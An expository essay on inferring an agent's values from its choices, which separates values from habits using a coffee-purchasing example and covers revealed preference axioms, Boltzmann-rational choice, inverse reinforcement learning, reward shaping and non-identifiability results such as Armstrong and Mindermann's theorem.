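# Inferring an agent's standing preferences from its behaviour, and telling values from habits

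## What it means to read a preference off behaviour

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what an agent wants from what it does. Economists infer preferences from purchases, psychologists and biologists from choices in the laboratory, and computer scientists from recordings of people or programs at work. An *agent* is anything that selects among options, such as a shopper, a mouse, a committee or a piece of software. A *choice* is the selection of one available option, such as an apple from a bowl that also holds a pear. Inference is difficult because behaviour has other causes besides wants. For example, a guest may take the apple because she likes apples or because it was on top.

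A *preference* is a disposition to choose one option over another. Someone who would take the apple whenever the bowl holds both fruits prefers apples in this sense, whatever she thinks or feels about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines the word more narrowly, as a subjective comparative evaluation in which the agent ranks one thing against another from its own point of view. The wider meaning lets an observer report a preference before asking whether an evaluation underlies it. A *standing preference* persists over time. A man who buys an umbrella in a downpour need not have a standing preference for umbrellas, since the rain explains the purchase.

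A *value* is a standing preference for an outcome or feature that comes from how the agent evaluates it, so the agent changes its means when circumstances change. A commuter who values arriving on time takes the bus when the trains stop. A *habit* is a disposition to repeat a response to a cue, whatever the outcome is now worth to the agent. A commuter who still walks to the old platform a week after the train switched platforms is acting from habit.

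### The purchasing agent

Suppose a purchasing agent, which could be an employee or a program, orders coffee for an office through a website. It has chosen supplier A in 18 of 20 orders. A is certified for labour standards, takes the fewest clicks to order from, appears first in the list of suppliers, and filled the previous order.

Four explanations fit this record. The agent may value decent working conditions and pick A for its certificate. It may want to save effort. It may look at the top of the list and seldom read further, in which case the direction of its attention explains the orders. Or the order form may have become a cue to which it responds, by habit, with A. (Convenience is also something an agent can care about. The contrast in this example is between caring about labour standards and caring about clicks.)

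All four explanations predict that the next coffee order will go to A. They part company when a rival, supplier B, takes over one of A's advantages and everything else stays as it was:

| Explanation | B takes over the certificate | B becomes the quickest to order from | B moves to the top of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value (labour standards) | B | A | A |
| Convenience | A | B | A |
| Attention | A | A | B |
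| Habit | A | A | A |

The table is simplified. In it, a single explanation is the whole truth, the agent knows who holds the certificate, and scrolling takes no effort. Real agents have mixed motives. The differences between the explanations still matter in practice. An office manager can ignore them if she only wants to forecast the coffee bill. But if she wants to give the same agent the furniture budget and trust it to avoid sweatshops, she needs to know which explanation is right, because only the first gives her any reason for that trust.

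A *domain* is a set of situations that share options, cues and consequences. Coffee orders on one website form one domain, and furniture orders from a printed catalogue form another. Moving the agent to a new domain can distinguish between rival explanations of its behaviour if they predict different choices there.

Computer scientists describe the same problem with four further terms. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy of ordering from A with probability 0.9 matches the record of 18 in 20. A *reward function* represents what the agent values by giving each action in each situation a numerical score, such as 1 for a certified order and 0 for any other. The *planner* is the process, including its errors and biases, that turns a reward function into a policy. One planner compares every supplier on the site, while another stops at the first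 tolerable one. The *dynamics* are the rules for how actions lead from one situation to the next. For example, an order placed on Monday puts coffee in the cupboard on Wednesday.

The observer sees samples of the policy and has to infer the reward function without seeing the planner that links them. An agent that cares about certificates and compares every supplier will buy from A, but so will an agent that is indifferent to labour standards and picks the first supplier on the list. Without any assumptions about the planner, an observer can fit almost any reward function to the orders.

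### Revealed preference theory

Economists met a version of this problem in the theory of consumer demand. Most of them had once explained decisions by how much pleasure each option yields. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and argued that economists should only compare options as better or worse. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to go further and begin with choices alone. The philosopher Guala reports in *Preferences* (2019) that Samuelson found the standard analysis of demand needs only one modest restriction on how people choose, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, an agent that chooses X from a menu that also contains Y must not choose Y and reject X from any menu containing both.

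Prices make the axiom testable. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* sets out the procedure. The observer records what a consumer bought and at what prices, then counts every other basket she could have bought for the same money or less as one she passed over. Suppose coffee costs 2 a packet and tea 1, and a shopper buys four packets of coffee and two of tea for 10. Two packets of coffee and five of tea would have cost her 9, so she has revealed a preference for the first basket over the second. If the two prices then swap and she buys the second basket for 12, when the first would have cost 8, she has broken the weak axiom. No stable ranking on which more is better can account for both purchases.

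The weak axiom compares baskets two at a time. The strong axiom also rules out longer loops, in which a consumer reveals a preference for X over Y, for Y over Z, and for Z over X. According to the encyclopaedia article *Revealed Preference*, Houthakker showed that the strong axiom is both necessary and sufficient for a consumer's demand to fit a preference ordering. Afriat's theorem is the corresponding result for a given data set, and it states the conditions under which the data are consistent with maximising some utility function (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). A utility function here is a set of numbers that rise with the ranking, so doubling them all leaves the ranking unchanged.

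Consistent choices show that one ranking can represent everything the agent did, but not where that ranking came from. For example, a purchasing agent that always orders from the alphabetically first supplier satisfies the weak and strong axioms of revealed preference on every possible menu. Its choices maximise a function that assigns higher numbers to suppliers earlier in the alphabet, but that function describes only alphabetical order. An agent that always takes the option with the fewest clicks also satisfies both axioms, as long as the number of clicks for each supplier stays fixed.

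Inconsistent choices do not show that an agent lacks values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a visitor who stays for tea when the alternative is to go home, but leaves in a hurry when his friend offers tea or cocaine. He chose tea over home from one menu and home over tea from the other, which is formally inconsistent but easy to understand. He learned something about the evening from the offer of cocaine, and that changed what "tea at this friend's house" meant to him. An observer can restore consistency by describing the options more finely, but must then decide which differences between situations matter to the agent, which is part of what the choices were supposed to reveal.

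The simplest method of constructing preferences from choices ignores how often the agent makes each choice. It counts X as at least as good as Y if the agent ever chooses X from a menu containing Y. Suppose that A and B were both available for all 20 orders, and the agent ordered A 18 times and B twice. Then A counts as at least as good as B, and B as at least as good as A, so the agent counts as indifferent between them. An observer who wants to use the frequencies needs a model that assigns probabilities to choices.

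An agent that switches between two options may be indifferent between them, but it may also be unable to compare them. The earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test that adds a small bonus to one option and repeats the choice. An indifferent agent should now choose that option every time, so if the agent still switches, it could not compare the two. In the coffee example, the bonus could be a small discount from B. The test works only if the observer already knows that the agent wants the discount, so it relies on assuming one preference to identify another.

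### Beliefs, and what a choice is for

An agent's choices depend on its beliefs as well as its preferences. In Guala's example, Tony and Vincent both dine at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed tonight. An observer who knew their beliefs could infer their preferences from their behaviour, but would need to know their preferences to infer their beliefs. Samuelson's approach avoided this circularity by assuming that consumers know exactly what they are choosing between. An observer can't assume this of the purchasing agent, which may care a good deal about labour standards but order from A because it falsely believes that B has no certificate.

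Background information can help an observer distinguish what an agent wants from what it believes. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can, and taking the can fits both explanations equally well. If the observer already knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake becomes the more likely explanation.

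Even when an agent's beliefs are known, its behaviour is ambiguous in a second way, because it may choose something for its own sake or for what it leads to. Whether someone prefers wood to bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a room or build a shelter. Consumers may prefer drinking coffee to drinking tea, while merchants may prefer stocking coffee to stocking tea. A record of who acquired coffee would not distinguish these two preferences.

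De Font-Reaulx makes the distinction exact by defining the total worth of an outcome to an agent as its worth in itself plus the worth of the difference the agent believes it makes to other outcomes they care about. In his example, Miriam gets a flu shot. If she thinks the shot raises her chance of escaping flu from 90 to 96 per cent, and escaping flu is worth 100 points more to her than catching it, the shot is worth 0.06 × 100 = 6 points to her, even if being vaccinated is worth nothing in itself. If she believed she was already immune, the shot would be worth nothing to her.

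A utility function assigns the shot 6 points but does not record why Miriam values it. De Font-Reaulx argues that this omission causes trouble for inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods that estimate a reward function from observed behaviour, because a program that watches Miriam may conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. A program whose model of the dynamics links the shot to the flu can also consider that she gets the shot to avoid the flu. But her visit to the clinic does not show which explanation is right, and the two lead to different predictions about what she will do in a year when the vaccine does not work.

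The value explanation of the coffee orders also has two versions. The agent may want farm workers to have decent conditions, or it may pick certified coffee because the office pays a bonus for certified purchases. Either agent would switch from A to B when the certificate did, but only the one that cares about farm workers would still do so after the bonus ended.

### Causes of choice or summaries of it

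Economists and philosophers disagree about whether a preference is a psychological state that helps to cause choices or a summary of the choices an agent makes or would make. They would still disagree even if an observer could settle every question about the agent's beliefs and purposes.

The economists Gul and Pesendorfer hold the summary view, on which a preference only summarises choices, as does the game theorist Ken Binmore, who denies that preferences cause choices. The view is appealing because it doesn't require access to minds. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh 2020) sets out two objections to it. First, if "the agent prefers A" only restates that it picks A, using the preference to explain the choice is circular. Second, a good scientific explanation should, other things equal, name causes, which a summary does not. Vredenburgh replies that both objections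 rest on a mistaken view of explanation, and that a preference can explain choices by unifying them under one pattern. This reply is somewhat convincing when the pattern covers a wide range of choices. An office manager could learn a good deal from a single ranking that covered the agent's coffee, paper and furniture orders, but a ranking drawn from 20 coffee orders would give her little information beyond the orders themselves.

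Hausman (2023), in *subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable" and takes preferences to be evaluations in the mind of the agent. One reason to think so is that Tony's choice of dinner makes sense only as the joint product of what he wants and what he believes. Another is that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter prefers one candidate's victory, though she chooses only how to mark her ballot. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, answers the point about beliefs by conceding that they may enter into the description of the options, while holding that preference itself can remain a matter of behaviour. On this account, Pizza Vesuvio was never among Tony's options. The concession rescues the theory, but an observer can no longer identify Tony's options just by looking at the restaurants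 on the street, and has to find out what he thought was open.

Guala rejects both views. He takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different causes. In one example, Tony fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time he felt sick, the second time he remembered the illness and decided against it, and the third time he refused out of habit, without thinking. Guala counts all three refusals as expressions of one preference. The account also covers agents without human-like minds. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are slower to abandon a good shell than a poor one, and a hiring committee can rank candidate A above B, B above C and C above A purely because of its voting rules.

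That breadth suits economists, who mostly want to know what people will buy. It does not help the office manager work out whether the agent would choose a certified chair, because on Guala's account the agent prefers A whichever of the four explanations is true. The same problem arises for Hausman's total evaluations if they include everything that makes an option attractive, both the saved clicks and the certificate.

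Guala gives a reason to look at choices under changed conditions. He argues that a preference explains both why Tony usually dines at Vesuvio and why he would stop if Vesuvio charged five dollars more for his favourite pizza. A cocaine habit that no change in cost affected would fall outside the theory of choice, he says, but even addicts are rarely so unresponsive. Sensitivity to circumstances comes in degrees, so a purchasing agent that stays with A when B becomes one click quicker might still switch if B were twenty clicks quicker. A single unchanged order is therefore weak evidence of habit.

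## How choices are turned into an estimate of values, and what one environment leaves open

To infer the purchasing agent's values from its 18 orders in 20, an observer has to assume how values produce choice probabilities. For each candidate set of values, she then works out how probable the recorded choices would be if the agent had those values, which is the candidate's *likelihood*. She also states how plausible she found each candidate before seeing the choices, which is its *prior* probability. She multiplies each candidate's prior by its likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The results are the candidates' *posterior* probabilities.

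### From 18 orders in 20 to a utility gap

An agent is *Boltzmann-rational* if it chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. For two suppliers the rule is

P(A) = exp(u(A)/T) / (exp(u(A)/T) + exp(u(B)/T)),

where u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of the two orders and T is the *temperature*. At a high temperature the agent chooses almost at random, and as T approaches 0 it almost always takes the better option. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey econometrics and machine learning side by side and show that both fields now rely on this formula, having started independently.

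Dividing P(A) by P(B) gives exp((u(A) − u(B))/T), so the utility gap between the suppliers equals T times the logarithm of the odds. An agent that orders from A with probability 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, which implies a gap of ln 9, about 2.20, at temperature 1 and about 4.39 at temperature 2. The choices determine only the ratio of gap to temperature, so an agent with a mild preference that chooses consistently can produce the same record as one with a strong preference that chooses more randomly.

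Twenty orders do not establish that the probability is exactly 0.9. If the agent picks A with probability p each time, independently of earlier orders, the likelihood of a particular sequence with 18 As and 2 Bs is p¹⁸(1 − p)². Suppose the temperature is 1 and there are three possible gaps, each with a prior of one third: no gap (p = 0.5), a gap of 1.39 (p = 0.8) and a gap of 2.20 (p = 0.9). Their likelihoods are about 0.000001, 0.00072 and 0.0015, and their posteriors are about 0.04, 32 and 68 per cent. Indifference is therefore very improbable, but the largest gap is only about twice as probable as the middle one.

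The formula does not specify where the randomness comes from. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the formula in two ways. Economists suppose that the agent always takes the best option, but that each option's utility includes a random shock that the agent sees and the observer does not. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the choices follow the Boltzmann rule. Machine-learning researchers suppose that the agent randomises because its objective rewards *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. Kang proves that with matching settings the two accounts produce identical records of situations and choices. So the two orders from B could come from an agent that saw a discount on those days, or from one that sometimes picks at random.

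The same calculation can be done with the four explanations of the coffee orders (value, convenience, attention and habit) in place of the three gaps. If each predicts an order from A with probability 0.9, each has the same likelihood, 0.0015. If the office manager's priors were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the products are 0.0006, 0.00045, 0.0003 and 0.00015. Dividing each by their total, 0.0015, returns the original priors. The likelihoods would also cancel with 2,000 orders, 1,800 of them from A. A longer record narrows the estimate of the 0.9 but gives no information about which explanation produced it.

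This exact tie depends on all four explanations giving the same probability for each order. If a model of habit made each order from A increase the chance of another, the position of the two B orders in the sequence would provide some evidence. But the observer would have to commit to that model first.

### Choices that change the situation

A coffee order also affects later choices, since it determines what is in the cupboard next week. The standard model for such cases is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ to the power t. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it is one step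 away and 8.1 if it is two.

The long-run worth of an action, which textbooks write as Q(s,a), has two parts:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (expected value of the next state).

A Boltzmann-rational agent that plans ahead applies the choice rule to Q instead of to the immediate reward. The observer can still compute likelihoods by solving the agent's planning problem for each candidate reward function and multiplying the probabilities of the observed actions, though solving it repeatedly takes a lot of computation. But the choices are evidence only about Q, which combines immediate and future reward.

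A researcher could skip the reward function and copy the agent's policy. Rawat and Rust explain why economists usually want more than a copy. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that it is hard to predict the effect of a cut from past data. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax, then computed how people with those preferences would behave under other rates. Their model predicts that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions. A copied policy could not support this forecast, because it would describe only how people behave under the present tax. The forecast is reliable only if the estimated preferences are accurate.

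Inverse reinforcement learning began in machine learning with a paper by Ng and Russell in 2000. They assumed an agent that always takes a best action and a reward R that depends only on the state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the central theorem: the observed policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

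P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states, under the observed policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent collects from each state onward if it keeps to its policy. The condition therefore means that the agent could not do better in any state by taking action a once and then returning to its policy.

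Many reward functions satisfy these inequalities. A reward of 0 everywhere always does, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule that selects the reward function under which the observed actions are better than the next-best actions by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards so that most states get a reward of 0. This rule produces a simple reward function, but the observed behaviour supports it no more than the others that satisfy the inequalities.

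Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes that the agent chooses noisily rather than perfectly. In its common form, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as whether an order is certified and whether it takes few clicks. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, gives the rule for improving the weights. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight is the amount of the corresponding feature in the record minus the amount expected under the current model. Fitting stops when these amounts match for every feature.

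Feature matching can't separate the weights of two features that always occur together, as they do in the coffee orders. Each order from A counts as one unit of "certified" and one unit of "few clicks", and each order from B counts as neither. With both weights at 0 and a temperature of 1, the model predicts 10 orders from A. The record contains 18, so the slope is 8 for both features. If a program starts there, both weights rise together until they reach 1.10 each, where their sum is 2.20 and the model predicts 18 orders. The even split comes entirely from the starting point, so it isn't evidence that the agent cares equally about labour standards and saved clicks. Weights of 2.20 and 0, in either order, fit the record just as well.

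More data of the same kind would not help. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for weighted-sum rewards a standard entropy-based method has a squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded sequences. But their measure counts error in each combination of weights according to how sharply the fit changes with that combination. In the coffee example, the fit depends only on the sum of the two weights, so error in their difference would not count. The guarantee could therefore hold even if the observer learned nothing about whether the agent cares about certificates.

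Leaving out a feature causes a different error. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs, constraints and other influences that the model omits. If the observer never records the order of the list, she will attribute any effect of A's place at the top to the agent's liking for A.

### Every reward that fits one policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that much of this ambiguity would remain with perfect data and no restriction on the reward, so particular methods and badly chosen features cannot fully explain it. They consider a Boltzmann-rational agent that plans over an unlimited future. The observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature, and has watched long enough to know the agent's policy exactly. She also knows that the agent has no other biases, which is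 a generous assumption.

The derivation is short. Write π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s. The Boltzmann rule gives

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/T),

where V(s) is the value of being in state s and also the quantity that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns this into T ln π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Replacing Q with its two parts, and moving the reward to one side, gives

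r(s,a) = T ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state).

The observer knows everything on the right side of the formula except V, and Cao and colleagues prove that any function v of the state is compatible with the policy. Substituting v for V in the formula gives a reward. If the agent's state values under that reward are v, the discounted terms cancel in Q, leaving Q(s,a) = T ln π(a|s) + v(s). The exponentials of Q/T then sum over actions to exp(v(s)/T), because the probabilities sum to 1, so the value of state s is v(s), as assumed. The equation for state values has only one solution, so that solution is v, and the agent's policy under this reward is the observed one.

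Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so n numbers remain undetermined. For an agent with five actions on a grid of 100 squares, the observer needs 500 numbers but can learn only 400 independent combinations of them.

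The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward equal to the temperature times the logarithm of the policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) identifies this as a reward that always fits. At temperature 1, an order from A scores ln 0.9, or −0.11, and an order from B scores ln 0.1, or −2.30. These scores differ by 2.20, as they should, but they only restate how often the agent orders from each. Such a reward exists for any agent whose actions all have some chance of occurring, including one that acts from habit alone.

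An example with two states shows how much the rewards that fit the same behaviour can differ. An agent in one of two rooms can stay or go through the door to the other room. The door always works, the discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. The agent stays with probability 0.9 in room 1 and 0.5 in room 2. Setting v to 0 in both rooms gives the plain reward in the table below. Setting v to 0 in room 1 and 5 in room 2 gives the shifted reward, which adds v(current room) − 0.9 × v(next room) to each entry of the plain reward.

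| Action | Probability | Plain reward | Added term | Shifted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 1 | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Go from room 1 to room 2 | 0.1 | −2.30 | −4.5 | −6.80 |
| Stay in room 2 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 | −0.19 |
| Go from room 2 to room 1 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 5 | 4.31 |

The shifted reward raises the value of being in room 2 by 5 points. For an agent in room 1, going to room 2 now lowers the immediate reward by 4.5 points and raises the later reward by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, so the total is unchanged. For an agent in room 2, staying adds 0.5 points immediately and 4.5 later, while leaving adds 5 immediately and nothing later. Both actions gain 5 points, so the gap between them stays the same and the policy doesn't change.

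The two rewards nevertheless describe different agents. Under the plain reward, an agent in room 2 gets the same from either action. Under the shifted reward, it earns 4.31 points for leaving and loses 0.19 for staying, but still leaves only half the time because leaving means giving up a valuable room. If the observer's prior favoured the plain reward by 3 to 1, her posterior would still favour it by 3 to 1 after any number of visits to the rooms.

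The plain reward also makes every state worth exactly 0, so an agent with this reward gains nothing by looking ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly assume this case. These methods model the probability of an action as depending only on its immediate reward, which in effect assumes a short-sighted demonstrator.

Ng and colleagues had described the added terms in 1999, while studying how to train agents faster. In *potential shaping*, a designer picks any function of the state, called the potential, and adds to each step's reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. Over a whole path the additions cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change. The added terms in the table are shaping terms with −v as the potential. Kang, drawing on Cao and colleagues and on a 2002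 result by the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, states that for given dynamics and discount factor, two rewards produce the same Boltzmann policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) extend this result in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proving the corresponding formula for continuous states, such as positions and speeds.

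### Which ambiguities matter

Some of the ambiguity in the reward function is harmless. Amin and Singh call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment that has the same states. Adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, doesn't change the agent's decisions. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this *representational unidentifiability*. They also use the term for the fact that no experiment can rule out a reward of 0 everywhere, since an indifferent agent may do anything.

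Both kinds of change are harmless only under certain conditions. Amin and Singh's agent always takes a best action, so the size of the gap between actions doesn't affect it. A Boltzmann-rational agent, however, becomes more consistent if its rewards double and its temperature stays the same. In the coffee example, doubling the gap to 4.39 at temperature 1 would raise the share of orders from A from 90 to nearly 99 per cent. Rescaling such an agent's rewards is harmless only if its temperature changes by the same factor. Adding a constant to the rewards is harmless only if the agent can't affect how long the task lasts, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each page it opens and can stop at any time. Adding 2 points per page turns the loss into a gain of 1, which gives the agent a reason to keep browsing.

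Amin and Singh call it *experimental unidentifiability* when two rewards fit an agent's behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y and pass through y whenever one of the shortest paths to x goes that way. Its behaviour in the original maze fits both accounts. Moving the walls can reveal whether y matters to the agent, and a further maze can show that it settles for y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11.

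They also measured how much a single environment can leave undetermined about an agent's rewards. They simulated an agent in a grid of 100 squares that received 10 points in one square, 1 point in each of five others and nothing elsewhere. They generated 100 random mazes and applied a version of Ng and Russell's selection rule to the agent's full policy in one maze at a time, with several settings of the penalty. Even the best estimate was wrong by more than 5 points, half the range of the scale, for at least one square.

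The plain and shifted rewards for the two-room agent also predict different behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose the door out of room 2 jams, so trying it leaves the agent in room 2. Both actions now have the same future, and only the immediate rewards affect the choice. Under the plain reward, the two actions are worth the same, so the agent should try the door half the time. Under the shifted reward, trying the door is worth 4.5 points more than staying, so the agent should try it 98.9 per cent of the time. The observer could not have used records from the old environment to work out which forecast was right.

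This is consistent with Ng and colleagues' proof that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment, because the added term in their version depends on where the agent actually ends up. An agent that tries the jammed door and stays in room 2 would get 0.5 extra points, the same as for staying on purpose, and the forecast would remain at one half. In the table, the added term depends on the action, so an agent that tries the door collects the 5 points whether or not the door opens.

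As long as the door works, the observer can explain the agent's behaviour either by a reward for trying the door whatever happens, which is close to a habit, or by a reward for reaching the other room, which is close to a value.

### Choosing one reward by convention

Econometricians usually settle on a single reward by picking an *anchor action* in each state and setting its reward to 0. The policy then determines all the other rewards. If staying is the anchor in the two-room example, the value of room 2 satisfies V = 0.69 + 0.9V, where 0.69 is minus the logarithm of the probability of staying, so V is 6.93. The same calculation gives 1.05 for room 1. With these values, the formula gives a reward of −7.49 for going from room 1 to room 2 and 5.29 for going back.

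Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is correct for behaviour in the original environment, but the choice of anchor can change the model's predictions in a new one. Anchoring on staying and anchoring on going through the door both fit the original policy perfectly. With staying as the anchor, the model predicts that the agent will try the jammed door 99.5 per cent of the time. With going through the door as the anchor, the estimated reward for staying in room 2 is 0.76, and the model predicts that the agent will try the jammed door only 32 per cent of the time.

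An anchor is only a convention unless someone knows the anchor action's reward from another source. In the coffee example, the office manager would need to know independently what some order was worth to the agent.

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of carrying an estimated reward from one environment into another with different dynamics. One estimates the reward first and then plans with it, and the other solves for both at once. The joint method makes the result less sensitive to errors in the first environment, and tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment supported their theory. But both methods aim at the same reward, which is well defined only after Hao and colleagues choose a normalisation. Better statistics bring the estimate closer to the chosen reward but can't show that the choice was right. Belomestny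 and colleagues use least squares to single out one reward. They describe it as a representative of the rewards that fit, and say that their method does not remove the ambiguity.

Another approach is to restrict what the reward can depend on. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2017, trains a program to separate a reward that depends only on the state from a shaping term. Kang finds that the separation works when four conditions hold: the reward depends only on the state, the outcome of each action is certain, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum. If any condition fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

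The first of these conditions is a claim about the agent that its behaviour can contradict. No reward that depends only on the room fits the two-room agent. Under such a reward, staying in room 1 nine times in ten would mean that room 1 is better, but staying in and leaving room 2 equally often would mean that the rooms are equally good. Adding a fixed penalty of 1.10 points for using the door, and making the reward for being in room 1 0.71 points higher, reproduces the policy exactly. An agent with these rewards would try the jammed door a quarter of the time. The observer now has a single estimate of how much the agent values convenience and how much it prefers room 1, but she obtained it by assuming that the agent cares about nothing else.

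An observer can sometimes learn more from a single environment without such an assumption, if the agent faces a deadline. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and colleagues, prove that a known deadline can fix the reward up to a constant. The reward must stay the same over time, the observer must know what the final state is worth to the agent, and the available actions must lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states. Suppose the two-room agent has two steps left and gains nothing from where it finishes. At the last step it has no future to consider, so its choices in each room reveal the gap between the immediate rewards there. Its choice one step earlier depends on those same rewards and on how much the next room is worth, which the observer can calculate by subtraction.

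The deadline helps because it changes how much the future matters to the agent while the immediate rewards stay the same. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent under two discount factors, or under sufficiently different dynamics, can also determine the reward up to a constant.

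## Why an agent of unknown rationality can be assigned almost any values

The observer of the two-room agent knew how it chose, but most agents' planners are unknown. People forget things, misjudge odds and give in to temptation in systematic ways that random noise does not describe. An observer who doesn't know how well an agent plans has to infer its planner and its reward function together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that she cannot do this from behaviour alone, and argue that preferring simple explanations does not help.

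In the easiest case for the observer, she knows the dynamics and the agent's whole policy, which gives one action for every situation, so she can already predict everything the agent will do. The planner p can be any function from reward functions to policies, and p and a reward function R are *compatible* with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π.

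Suppose A is the cheapest supplier on the site, and the purchasing agent orders from A whenever A has coffee in stock and from B otherwise. Someone could still claim that the agent wants to spend as much of the office's money as possible. The claim fits every order if the agent's planner picks suppliers regardless of what the agent wants.

Amin and Singh could learn more about their maze-running agent by moving the walls, but only because they assumed that it always took a best path. Without that assumption, a new maze may not help, because the policy in the theorem already specifies what the agent does in every situation.

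This ambiguity could lead a helper that acts on the agent's behalf to choose badly. The helper's *regret* is the reward the best policy would have received minus the reward its own policy receives. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, who showed that whatever the helper does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible regret. With two suppliers and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest regret on one order is 2, for picking a supplier worth −1 when the other was worth 1. A helper that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 in that case, and no other policy guarantees less. Watching the agent does not improve the guarantee, because every reward function fits the agent's behaviour.

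### Three explanations that fit any behaviour

The spendthrift explanation is easy to dismiss because it combines an odd reward with an odd planner. But Armstrong and Mindermann describe three simpler pairs that anyone can construct from the policy alone:

| Explanation | Reward for what the agent does | Reward for anything else | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Returns the observed policy whatever the reward |
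| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Three different explanations all predict the observed policy. Under the indifferent explanation, the agent wants nothing and acts as it does anyway. Under the greedy explanation, it wants to do exactly what it does and never makes a mistake. Under the anti-greedy explanation, it hates everything it does and always makes the worst possible choice.

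The greedy explanation redescribes a habit as a value. It gives the commuter who still walks to the old platform 1 point for walking there, so he counts as a perfectly rational man who likes the old platform. This is possible because a reward function can give any score to any action in any situation, whatever the action leads to. The indifferent explanation makes the opposite mistake of redescribing a value as a habit. It treats a commuter who takes the bus when the trains stop, because he values arriving on time, as a man with no values and two fixed responses, one for days with trains and one for days without.

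These two explanations agree about what the agent does in every situation. They disagree only about what it would do with a different reward function, which would change the greedy planner's choices but not the indifferent planner's. Feeding an animal until food loses its appeal may not settle which explanation is right, because an observer can treat hunger as part of the situation. The policy then already includes what the animal does when it is full, and both explanations fit that too.

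### Why simplicity does not remove them

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Their argument has two steps.

A program that describes a compatible pair needs only one short extra instruction, "apply p to R", to output the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A program that outputs the policy likewise needs only a short addition to output any of the three pairs in the table. For the greedy pair, the addition gives 1 point to the action the policy picks and defines a loop that finds the highest-scoring action. Each of the three pairs is therefore at most a small number of bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

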